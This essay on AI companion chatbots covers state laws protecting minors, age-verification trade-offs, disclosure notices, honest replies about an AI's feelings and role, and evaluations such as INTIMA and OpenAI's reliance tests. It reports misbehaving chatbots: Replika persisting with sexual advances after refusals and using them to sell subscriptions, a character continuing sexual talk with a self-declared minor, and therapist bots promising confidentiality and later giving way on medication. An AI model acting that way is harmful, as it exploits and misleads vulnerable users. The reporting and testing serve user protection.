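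A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, regulates how companions behave with minors. From January 1, it prohibits a dozen features when a companion talks to a minor. The chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions or an actual relationship with the child. It also may not use flattery, send sexually explicit material or encourage secrecy, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Teenagers may still have an AI friend, but it presumably may not claim to have missed them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, says that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell where ordinary responsiveness becomes illegal. McQue reports that technology firms are trying to word state laws so that they exempt some of the firms' main products.

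A ban on romance alone would miss much of what worries teenagers. *What Parents Can See* (2026) analysed Reddit posts by parents and teenagers. Attachment and dependence was the risk teenagers raised most often, at 19%, and few raised sexual content. Teenagers may be reluctant to write about sex, and those who post on Reddit aren't typical. Still, people can become attached to an AI friend too, and a rule against romance wouldn't have covered Raine's conversations with ChatGPT. With a full ban, the company also doesn't have to judge when a friendship has turned romantic.

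The bill's opponents reply that it would take away helpful uses of AI companions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the examples of an isolated teenager practising social interaction and a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a younger child. The bill gives such parents no way to consent to this. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that companions can benefit minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. The therapist example is the weakest, since the good trial results came from purpose-built tools, not companion characters. Users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* said that many teenagers come for comfort and creativity rather than sex, and one recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material.

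The evidence supports banning romantic and sexual roles for minors, and limiting how an AI friend behaves, more strongly than it supports banning all companions for them. But a company that can't stop its characters from flirting with children shouldn't offer children any characters, and Character.AI's record suggests that it couldn't stop them.

### Finding out who is a minor

These rules all depend on the company knowing which users are minors. Replika's developer, Luka, said it excluded minors, but it had no way to check users' ages until February 2023. That month Italy's data protection authority ordered it to suspend the service in Italy, citing risks to children, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It had also found that Luka lacked a legal basis for processing users' data and that its newer age checks were still deficient, according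 to the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities. A Rome court has since annulled the authority's separate €15 million fine on OpenAI, mainly on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*.

The simplest form of age assurance is to ask for a date of birth. Users give up very little privacy, but a 13-year-old can get around it by typing a different year. It wouldn't be sufficient under the GUARD Act.

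A company can also predict age from behaviour. OpenAI says its system may consider the general topics someone discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. This can catch a teenager who gave a false birth date, but it reduces everyone's privacy, because the system has to analyse adults' behaviour to conclude that they are adults. OpenAI exempts people who verify their age, but they have to provide a selfie or an identity document to do so.

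OpenAI checks identity through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. This is far safer than storing passport scans alongside intimate chats, but users must trust a second company with their face or documents. EFF points out that millions of Americans have no current government ID and that others will stay away rather than identify themselves. People who tell a companion things they have told nobody else have particular reason to stay away.

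### What a 12% error rate means

The Decoder and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* both cite the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI's system classed 12% of minors as adults. This is a newspaper's account of an internal figure, and the system may have improved since. The figure also doesn't measure how many adults the system classed as minors.

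At that rate, 12,000 of every 100,000 minors would get the adult version. A prediction system typically scores how likely each account is to belong to a minor, and the company decides how high the score must be before it applies the teen version. Lowering that threshold would reduce the number of minors who get the adult version, but it would also give more adults the teen version.

Suppose a service has 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults. Only the 12% error rate in the table comes from the reporting, and the others are invented to show how the trade-off works.

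| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minors taken for adults | 12% | 3% |
| Minors who get the adult version | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of adults taken for minors | 5% | 15% |
| Adults who get the teen version | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Adults as a share of everyone in the teen version | 34% | 58% |

The stricter threshold keeps 9,000 more minors out of the adult version but puts 90,000 more adults into the teen one. The second number is larger because the service has nine times as many adults as minors, so even a modest error rate among adults affects many people. OpenAI is strict in principle, applying the teen version when it isn't confident of someone's age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version and objected to giving up privacy to get out.

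Most people would probably accept restricting ten adults for every minor if the adults lose only explicit role-play until they verify their age. The restriction is harder to justify if the teen version also blocks frank conversations about violence or health that an adult may need.

A general-purpose assistant could avoid much of this trade-off by using prediction only to choose the default version and requiring an identity check from anyone who asks for a romantic or sexual role. If 2% of the adults in the example asked for such a role, roughly the share who had used AI for romantic chat in the Elon survey, 18,000 adults would need a check. The 12,000 minors the system mistook for adults would face the same check if they asked. The verifier should learn only that a service needs to know whether someone is an adult, because the reason for asking is sensitive. This approach helps a dedicated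 romance app much less, since nearly all its users would need checking.

### Ending the role for a teenager who is attached to it

Better age checks will identify teenagers who already have an AI partner, and ending that relationship may hurt them. Users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* described age restrictions as losing a way to cope. They could support stronger protection for minors and still object to abrupt, total restrictions. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives.

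When a user says they are underage, sexual content has to stop immediately, even in the middle of a scene. One user in the study told a character that they were underage, and the character continued with sexual language and unwanted touching. Developers should test for this by having an adult tester claim to be 15 partway through a romantic role-play and checking every later reply.

The companion should end the romance at the same time, but it can continue the conversation. It could say, "You're under 18, so I can't be your boyfriend. That's a rule about me, and you haven't done anything wrong. How did the exam go?" It shouldn't plead, blame the company or hint that the user could try another birth date. If the teenager seems to be in danger, it should help them reach a person before explaining any rule.

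If the company is withdrawing friendly chat as well, it can do so gradually. Character.AI gave just under four weeks' notice and limited under-18s to two hours a day, planning to lower the limit before the cut-off. Afterwards they could still read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. This was a reasonable plan, though four weeks is short for someone who has talked to a character every night for a year. The GUARD Act would not allow a gradual transition, because it would require companies to freeze every existing companion account on the day it takes effect, until the user proves they are an adult. A company that expects such a law can start reducing access months earlier.

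Parents can help if they know the change is coming, so the company might tell them the date and what their child may feel. It shouldn't send them the chats, which may reveal a teenager's sexuality or something about the family. The company also shouldn't promise that the character will be waiting when the user turns 18, because that would give a 15-year-old a reason to hold on to the relationship for three years.

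## Making clear what the AI is and what role it plays

A user can be mistaken about a companion in several ways, and correcting one mistake may not correct the others. Some people think a human is typing. Others know the companion is software but believe it loves them. Still others are unsure of its role. They can't tell whether the friend they confide in has become their therapist, or whether "I'll always be here" was a promise or a line in a story.

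People most easily mistake an AI for a person in a short exchange they didn't seek out, such as a message from a stranger on a dating app. Someone who installed a companion app and named the character is much less likely to make that mistake.

Users come to believe that a companion AI has feelings partly because of its wording. People normally write "I missed you" only if they have missed someone, so readers infer the same of a chatbot that writes it. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, blames companies' design choices for chatbots that present themselves as having uniquely human qualities. Advertising also encourages the belief. Replika's maker has advertised it as "the AI companion who cares", although the company can vouch only for the chatbot's replies, not for a motive behind them.

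It often becomes unclear what role an AI is playing because the role shifts during a conversation. A chat about a CV can turn into one about panic attacks, and nothing on the screen changes. Some products also offer very different roles side by side. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes an app where cartoon characters and celebrities appear alongside characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. A user who has learned to treat one character as a game has to work out alone whether to treat the next one the same way.

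### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Lawmakers have dealt mainly with the first mistake. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, and that all twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Washington goes furthest by requiring companies to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors.

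New York's AI companion law has applied since November 2025. New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a clear spoken or written notice that the user "is not communicating with a human". The company must give this notice at the start of a conversation, though it need not do so more than once a day. If the conversation continues, the company must repeat the notice at least every three hours. According to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the state attorney general enforces the law, and users have no express right to sue.

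California's rule for adults is weaker. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a company to give notice that its chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Someone who has downloaded an app full of AI characters arguably wouldn't be misled. The law firm Skadden, in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025), points out that the statute doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests giving the notice anyway because injured users can sue. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would have required reminders every three hours for all users. The final version requires them only for users the company knows are minors.

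Even that reminder requirement is about to lapse. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second statute, Adam's Law, which deletes the section containing it. The deletion takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties don't begin until July 1, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). On a plain reading, California will have no rule on periodic reminders for minors during those six months, though a company would be foolish to switch them off.

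The newer laws also cover claims about feelings and relationships. Adam's Law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, or from simulating romantic interest in the child. The New York law that Governor Hochul signed in October goes further. Its ban on suggesting a personal relationship also covers any user whose age the company hasn't checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). An adult in New York may therefore have to prove their age before an AI can call itself their friend.

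| Law | Users it covers | What it requires | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Everyone | Notice that the user isn't communicating with a human, daily and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled | Notice that the chatbot is artificial and not human | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, for an injured user |
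| New York's law on unsafe features | Minors and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | No suggestion that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions, or has a personal, professional or authority role | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Adam's Law in California, mostly from July 2027 | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Periodic notices, and measures against claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | Up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation |

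Sources disagree about when New York's law on unsafe features starts. The bill's text gives January 1, 2027, as does an October report by the Associated Press. But *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a November report on the attorney general's new unit for AI, scams and privacy, gives June as the start of child chatbot protections. The safe course is to be ready in January. The first draft of the bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" when talking to minors. Legislators dropped that clause, which would have made conversations very awkward and probably would not have informed anyone.

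Developers also set their own rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, mostly relies on the model's judgment, but it sets a firm rule on this point. Claude must never deny being an AI "to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). So Claude can keep playing Teddy, the woodworker Vera fell in love with, but must admit to being an AI if she sincerely asks.

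The word "sincerely" leaves room for fiction. If a user is writing a detective story and a suspect asks the detective whether he is a robot, the AI can have the detective say no. If the user breaks off and writes, "Wait, is this a real person?", the AI should answer truthfully. When it is unclear whether a question is sincere, the AI should assume that it is, because interrupting the story does less harm than a false answer that might lead someone to plan a visit to a person who doesn't exist.

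### Whether reminders work

Alex Bores, a member of New York's Assembly, argued for reminding users that they are talking to an AI in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025). He accepts that users already know this, but worries that they gradually start treating the AI as a human with emotions. He thinks a reminder interrupts that process before an attachment forms.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study chatbots and health, disagree. In an opinion paper published in February 2026, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises, they argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine, and that knowing this doesn't stop strong attachments from forming and may even help them form. People confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or spread their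 secrets, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could therefore encourage the disclosures that deepen the bond.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminding users a companion isn't human can hurt them. Some users take comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't human, and a reminder may bring that sadness back at a bad moment. Laestadius says that telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human may make them "feel even more alone". Campos-Castillo fears that, in the most extreme case, a reminder might make someone want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message.

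Several studies support the claim that people become attached to a companion despite knowing it is an AI, and accounts like Vera's fit that claim. The claims that reminders deepen attachment or worsen loneliness are predictions. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them, which suggests that direct tests are still lacking. One final message can't show that a notice would produce such a wish in anyone, but it is reason enough not to send a notice in the middle of a conversation about suicide.

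Bores has no direct test to support him either, and there is some reason to doubt that a warning can do what he wants. A post on the Oxford Uehiro blog about people's habit of seeing minds in chatbots concedes that even a carefully designed intervention may not overcome it. He could still be right, because a notice after three hours is also a break, and a break might help whatever the notice says. A good trial would assign companion users to see a reminder that the companion is an AI, a suggestion to take a break, both or neither, then compare their loneliness, their emotional reliance and what they believe about the AI's feelings.

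In the meantime companies have to comply, but they have some room to do it kindly. Few users will see the three-hour notice, since people in the trials described earlier mostly chatted for minutes a day. New York requires the notice "at least every three hours", so the app can show it early, during a lull, instead of interrupting a confession. The notice should also appear outside the character's speech, for example as "Mia is an AI, not a human" in a grey bar, so that users take it as information. If Mia says the same sentence straight after the user has said something tender, it reads as a rejection.

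### What the AI should say about its feelings

Users who know that a companion is an AI may still ask whether it cares about them. Joanne Jang (2025), in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, gave OpenAI's answer while she led its work on model behaviour. She separates the question of whether a model is conscious from the question of how conscious it seems to its users. She doesn't think science can resolve the first without clear, falsifiable tests. OpenAI concentrates on the second question because companies have a lot of influence over how conscious a model seems, through the examples and tone they reward in training, and because social scientists can study the effects.

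Jang wants ChatGPT's default personality to be warm and thoughtful without trying to form an emotional bond. It may use ordinary words such as "think" and "remember". If someone asks how it is, it can reply "I'm doing well", because the question is small talk and users tire of constant reminders that it is only a language model. But Jang thinks OpenAI shouldn't give it a fictional backstory, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself, because these would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion.

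This is a sensible default for an assistant, though the boundary depends on who is reading. A person who wants a recipe will pass over "I'm doing well", but a user who already worries that the AI suffers may take it as a report of how the AI feels. The policy also covers only the default personality. Much of people's attachment to a companion comes from personas that users write themselves, and Teddy has the kind of backstory that Jang would leave out.

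In reply to the essay, a user called Starling wrote that people in these relationships aren't confused and take part knowingly. That is often true. Starling also argued that if a model is only code, OpenAI should let it run as designed. But OpenAI's training produces the model's manner either way, so there is no natural version to leave alone.

Jang doesn't want the model to deny having feelings outright either. Under OpenAI's guidelines, it was supposed to explain that there is no agreed definition or test of consciousness and discuss the matter openly. At the time, OpenAI's models often just answered "no", which she counted as a failure to follow the guidelines. This approach makes sense because a developer can train a model to say that it feels or that it doesn't, so neither answer gives the user much evidence of which is true. Most researchers assume that today's models feel nothing.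 A companion can report that assumption, but presenting it as established would overstate the evidence.

An earlier New York State Senate bill would have required a notice, in large capitals, that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human, which is true on any theory of consciousness. Some law firms' summaries still present the earlier wording as the law, so anyone drafting a notice should check the statute.

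Other critics think that developers already leave too much open. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that Anthropic's constitution presents an AI system as close to a person by writing about its "consciousness" and "wellbeing". Their worry is reasonable for a companion app, where a lonely user may take "nobody knows whether I have feelings" to mean "perhaps I do love you".

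A companion AI should leave open whether it is conscious but be definite about what is known. An ordinary companion does nothing between messages except, at most, run scheduled tasks, so "I missed you all day" is false whether or not a model can feel anything. "I turned down other people for you" is also false. A developer can rule out such lines in sincere conversation without taking a position on machine consciousness.

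These lines matter because some users act on them. In a 2022 study of 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health, Laestadius, Campos-Castillo and colleagues found that some users felt the companion had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after. The researchers treated this as part of what made the dependence resemble a human relationship. We can't tell from the posts how common the feeling is, but a user who has it may stay up late or put off leaving for the companion's sake. A notice that the companion isn't human wouldn't remove the feeling of responsibility, since people feel responsible for pets too.

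### Keeping the role clear

Most of these laws don't require companies to tell adult users which role an AI is playing. They mainly forbid certain claims, such as that the AI is a mental health professional. But the studies described earlier include many cases where users became upset because the AI's role was unclear. One woman was hurt when her AI partner ignored the commitment she expected during a role-played date, and other users complained of romantic undertones in family role-play. An accurate notice that the character was an AI would not have helped in either case.

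Developers can state each persona's role and limits in its profile, such as "Sam is an AI friend. He isn't a counsellor, and he doesn't do romance." They can also give users an obvious way to step outside a story, such as a button, after which the AI should speak plainly until the user returns to the story. When a conversation has moved the AI into a new role, it should mention this once, early on, when the user can more easily accept what it says about that role. An assistant that has spent three evenings discussing a divorce might say, "I'm glad to keep talking about this, but I'm not a counsellor, so tell me if you'd like help finding one."

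Users sometimes ask what the AI is or what role it plays before it tells them. The three questions below are common ways of asking. If the AI answers any of them vaguely, users are left to fill in the answer they hope for.

### "Do you love me?"

Suppose an adult who has talked to an AI friend for six months asks, outside any role-play, whether it has feelings for them. "Of course I do. I think about you every minute you're away" is a bad reply. The first sentence makes a claim nobody can support, and the second misdescribes how the software works. "I am a language model and do not have feelings" is also poor, because it claims more certainty than anyone has and sounds like a rejection.

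A better reply would be: "Not the way a person would, and I don't want you to count on me for that. I'm an AI. Most researchers think systems like me don't feel anything, and my saying otherwise wouldn't prove them wrong. I'm still happy to talk. What made you wonder tonight?" This reply gives the discouraging part first, so the user can't easily miss it, and then invites them to keep talking. If an adult has set up a love story and a character in it asks the question, the AI's character can say yes.

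### "Are we together?"

The answer depends on what the company offers, so the company needs to give the model its policy before anyone asks. In an app that allows adult romance, the AI could say: "In our story, yes, and we can carry on with it. Outside the story I'm an AI, so I can't share a home with you or sit with you in hospital. Which did you mean?" The final question matters because the user may not have separated the story from real life until then.

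A general-purpose assistant that declines the partner role should say so: "No. I like being someone you can talk to, but I'm an AI and I won't be your partner." The words "I like" and "someone" are still risky with a user looking for signs of love, so "You can keep talking to me" would be safer. Every product should decline the partner role when the user is a minor.

The worst reply is something like "What we have is special. Why put a label on it?" It keeps the user hoping without committing the company to anything, and a reviewer looking for false statements might pass it because it contains no outright lie. If the user responds by demanding exclusivity or sex, the AI has to set a limit as well as describe the relationship.

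### "Are you my therapist now?"

This question tends to come after the assistant's role has drifted. For example, someone may have started by asking for help with job applications and then spent the past three weeks describing panic attacks. A bad reply is "I can be whatever you need. You're safe here, and it all stays between us." The assistant accepts a professional role by avoiding the question, and it promises confidentiality that the company's terms may not provide. The therapist characters in the Character.AI test also promised confidentiality.

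If a user asks whether the AI is their therapist, a good reply is: "No. I'm an AI, and no clinician is following your case or checking on you between chats. I can listen, and I can help you work out what to tell a doctor. Have the attacks been getting worse?" This tells the user that nobody is monitoring them, which "I'm not a licensed professional" doesn't. Someone who believes a therapist is keeping track may reasonably stop looking for one. The AI should then act in line with this answer, because if it offers a diagnosis and a treatment plan the next day, the user will believe the plan despite what it said earlier.

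## Responding when a user escalates intimacy

A user can accept a plain answer about what the AI is and still ask for more intimacy the next evening. They may start using a pet name, then ask for a promise, then mention that they've stopped answering a friend's texts. These call for different replies, and a developer who treats them all as "getting too close" will be too strict about some and too relaxed about others.

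### What can escalate

Affection is usually harmless. Someone who writes "I love our chats" or signs off with "night, darling" often just wants a friendly answer.

A user may describe the relationship as exclusive, saying "You're the only one who understands me". If the companion agrees, it implicitly criticizes friends and relatives it knows only from the user's account. A user may also want sexual content, with or without affection. Others might seek commitment by asking the AI to marry them or promise never to leave, but the company can't guarantee that the companion will exist next year.

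Withdrawal from other people is different because it happens outside the chat, when the user cancels a dinner or lets a friendship lapse. It is the most worrying of the five and may involve no romantic language.

Any of these can increase without the others. A woman who calls the AI "darling" while it helps her plan her husband's birthday has only become more affectionate. A man who has never flirted with the AI may have stopped seeing his friends because he finds the AI easier company. A developer who searches only for romantic or sexual words would flag the woman's conversations and overlook the man's.

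### When the AI makes the advance

It also matters whether the user or the AI initiates greater intimacy. The company can agree to or decline a user's request, but if the AI initiates it, the company's product has made an advance to a customer.

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour by Replika. They collected 154,315 English reviews of the app posted on the US Google Play Store between 2017 and 2023, removed very short and very long ones, and kept the 35,105 that software rated as negative. A language model picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of such behaviour, and human annotators rejected 240 of those, leaving 800.

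In 22% of the 800 reviews, users described a chatbot that kept making advances after they objected. In 13% it sent or requested unwanted photos, and in 10% the behaviour began very early in the relationship. About 40% of the reviews were too short to classify further.

Another 11% of reviewers described controls that didn't work. They had voted down the chatbot's replies, told it to stop or picked a non-romantic relationship in the settings, but it carried on. One person had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent flirting. Some people who had chosen the romantic partner setting also complained that the chatbot was far more sexual than they wanted. Choosing romance doesn't mean an adult has agreed to sex, so a developer needs a separate setting for each.

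In 12% of the reviews, the chatbot started a romantic or sexual exchange and the app then asked for a subscription to continue it. The app offered one user blurred lingerie pictures seven messages into a first conversation, saying the AI had "missed" the user.

The study can't show how many users had these experiences. The 800 complaints make up about 2% of the negative reviews analysed, nobody checked them against chat logs, and people who welcomed the advances had no reason to complain. But the timing suggests the company's decisions mattered. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies. They peaked that December, when male avatars began sending erotic ones, and fell after the company restricted sexual features early in 2023. Press coverage may explain part of the change, since it could have affected what reviewers wrote about.

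In ordinary conversations the AI's advances are smaller and harder to spot, but a reviewer can look for them by checking whether each reply is more intimate than the user's message before it. If a user writes "I missed you today" and the companion answers "I've been aching for you", the AI has escalated, even though the user was the first to mention missing the other. A few exchanges like that can turn a friendship into a romance the user never asked for, and it would look like the user's idea to anyone who read only the user's messages.

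### Six ways to reply

| Reply | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Go along with it | An adult has chosen a role that includes this, and the rest of their life seems unaffected | The AI matches every step, so nobody decides where to stop |
| Stay warm but hold the role | A user shows affection to an AI friend | The user takes the warmth as a yes because the limit was vague |
| Name the change | The role has shifted over days or weeks and nobody has mentioned it | It sounds like an accusation, especially if it comes late |
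| Point to other people | The user is withdrawing, or ranks the AI above everyone they know | The user feels sent away, or has nobody to go to |
| Decline | The user wants something the product doesn't offer, or a promise the company can't keep | It feels like a rejection of the person |
| End the role-play | The user seems to take the story for fact, is in danger or says they are a minor | It is abrupt, or the AI slips back into the story minutes later |

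Most good replies combine two of these. An AI friend can decline a date warmly, and when it points out a change, the user will find that easier to hear if the AI also offers to keep talking.

A refusal usually feels cold because of how the companion delivers it. A character who has been chatty for weeks may suddenly turn formal, or change the subject as though the user had said something shameful. It helps to keep the character's ordinary voice, state the limit in one sentence and return to what the person was talking about: "I won't be your girlfriend, but I do want to hear how the interview went." The companion shouldn't apologise at length, because that makes the refusal seem more serious than it is.

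Developers can also block too much. One Replika reviewer had a partly sexual problem but couldn't raise it, because the app appeared to block sexual words for anyone without a subscription. A companion AI can refuse to write a sex scene and still talk frankly about sex. A keyword filter blocks both, and the user may have nobody else to ask.

A companion can also fail in the opposite way, by setting a limit and then dropping it. One of the Character.AI therapist chatbots described earlier was cautious about medication at first but gave way about 50 messages later. The same can happen with intimacy, because after two hundred affectionate messages, another affectionate reply is the most natural continuation. Giving in after repeated refusals also teaches the user to keep asking.

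A developer can repeat the limit in the instructions the model receives with every message, and store it in the companion's memory so it still applies the next day. The same memory should include limits that users set. If someone has said they have a boyfriend and want only friendship, they shouldn't have to repeat it.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI (2025) added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec that October. Under it, the assistant may not take part in any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people, or increase emotional closeness on its own initiative through undue familiarity or "proactive flirtation". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, said the aim was to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

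Wolfe called the section "root-level". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor developers can override a rule at that level, though they can change defaults such as tone. On a plain reading, then, a company building a companion on OpenAI's models can't instruct its character to flirt first.

The Model Spec illustrates the rule with pairs of good and bad replies. When a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight, the good reply offers to talk about it or about something else. In the bad reply, the assistant says it wishes it could hold the user and calls them special. Another user feels like giving up on friends who never understand. The good reply accepts that a short break can be all right, then asks whether the user has told those friends how they feel. The bad reply agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on "what you already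 have here with me".

A third example is less convincing. A user says they may be developing romantic feelings for the assistant and asks whether that's okay. The approved answer is that closeness is natural after many meaningful conversations, and that the feelings are fine if they don't harm the user's relationships or make them withdraw from life. This is kind and doesn't flatter the user, but it needs one more sentence saying whether the assistant will be their partner. Without it, a user who hopes so could read the answer, which ends with a smiling emoji, as permission to keep hoping.

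One half of the rule is also easier to enforce than the other, because a reviewer can find flirtation in a transcript but may not be able to tell from it whether a relationship undermines someone's desire for human company.

OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and that it can't cover every situation. But the company has kept the principle. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, states that the model shouldn't encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age.

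### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

On the day it published the new rule, OpenAI released *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The report also includes figures on how well the model responds. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change a good deal.

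ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown these signs.

OpenAI updated the model on October 3 with help from more than 170 clinicians. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the share of replies that complied with its policy on emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies in real use fell by about 80%. Clinicians who judged replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

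The first result sounds the most impressive but deserves the most caution. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact scores as 0.507 and 0.976, so failures fell by 95%. An AI grader assigned those scores by applying OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI also built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly, and almost any retraining would probably have brought some improvement. The clinicians' 42% doesn't contradict the 95%, because it is a comparison with a different model. But it is by far the smallest of the three figures and the only one based on human judgment of the replies.

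Across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health topics, the clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. Two people guessing at random between two equally common verdicts would agree half the time, so the clinicians were about midway between chance and perfect agreement. A compliance score of 97% shows that the model follows OpenAI's policy, but clinicians could still dispute many of its replies.

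OpenAI published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to reply when a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and mentions that people can surprise and challenge the user. It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier than talking to people.

That final question is the best part, because the answer might be shyness, a bad marriage or a night shift, and each would need different help. It would work better nearer the start, because the user currently gets a short speech in favour of human relationships before being asked what went wrong with their own.

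### Testing how a model responds

Developers who want to run such tests themselves can start with *INTIMA*, a public benchmark. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) picked 53 detailed personal accounts from 698 posts containing the word "companion" on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. They used these accounts to list the ways people treat an AI as a companion, such as naming it, grieving with it or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote example messages for 31 of these behaviours, and 368 messages remained after the researchers removed four poor ones.

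The tester sends each message to a model, and an AI grader rates the reply on eight traits. Four encourage companionship: agreeing too much, making human-like claims, trying to prolong the chat, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four set limits: directing the user to other people, admitting that the AI can't replace a professional, admitting its limits as a program, and declining a human role.

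Kaffee and colleagues tested four models available in 2025, and all of them encouraged companionship more than they set limits. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Replies that presented the AI as better than people were the rarest kind.

Kaffee and colleagues also conclude that models set fewer limits when users are more vulnerable, although their results vary by model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to decline a human role when users talked about love or friendship, but among the least likely to set limits when they disclosed loneliness or distress. OpenAI's o3-mini set more limits with those users. The conclusion therefore describes Claude better than o3-mini, and newer models may behave differently from both.

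A low score for encouraging companionship isn't always desirable. The benchmark counts follow-up questions as attempts to prolong the chat, so a friend who asks how the interview went scores worse than one who doesn't. It also marks phrases such as "I'm really glad to hear" as encouraging, and OpenAI's model reply contains a very similar phrase. A team that simply minimised these traits would end up with the cold companion described above. The ratings are more useful for finding replies that a person should review.

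Relying on a single AI grader is another weakness, because its biases affect every score. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the benchmark's ratings to conversations in which simulated users disclosed personal matters, and used a majority vote among three AI graders. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how often two outvoted the third. The three graders may also share the same biases.

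INTIMA also tests only one message at a time, so it can't detect when a model keeps a limit at first but drops it by the fortieth message. A developer can test for this by having a second AI play the user. The simulated user responds to whatever the model says, so it can flirt, sulk after a refusal and try again, and each run is different. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, describes tests of this kind with simulated users designed to push the model towards mistakes. OpenAI grades every reply in these conversations, whereas its standard tests grade only the last.

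Six ChatGPT models scored between 0.961 and 0.989 on emotional reliance in these tests. The two newest were at the lower end, though OpenAI didn't find a statistically significant decline. Each score is the share of replies that complied, so small differences add up over a long conversation. If mistakes occurred at random, a model that scored 0.989 would make at least one in about 28% of thirty-reply conversations, compared with about 70% for a model that scored 0.961. Neither figure predicts what ordinary users will see, because real mistakes cluster and OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases. Still, a developer should report the share of whole conversations that contain a failure as well as the share of replies.

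Tests that use invented messages can also give better results than tests based on real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of test for the voice models it released in July 2026. On artificial prompts written to probe OpenAI's policies, the main model scored 0.91 on emotional reliance, up from 0.72 for its predecessor. On prompts taken from real conversations, it scored 0.82, down from 0.88, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI explains that real conversations tend to be more ambiguous, have longer histories and include users who persistently steer the model. Intimacy escalates under those conditions, so the second result is more relevant to a companion.

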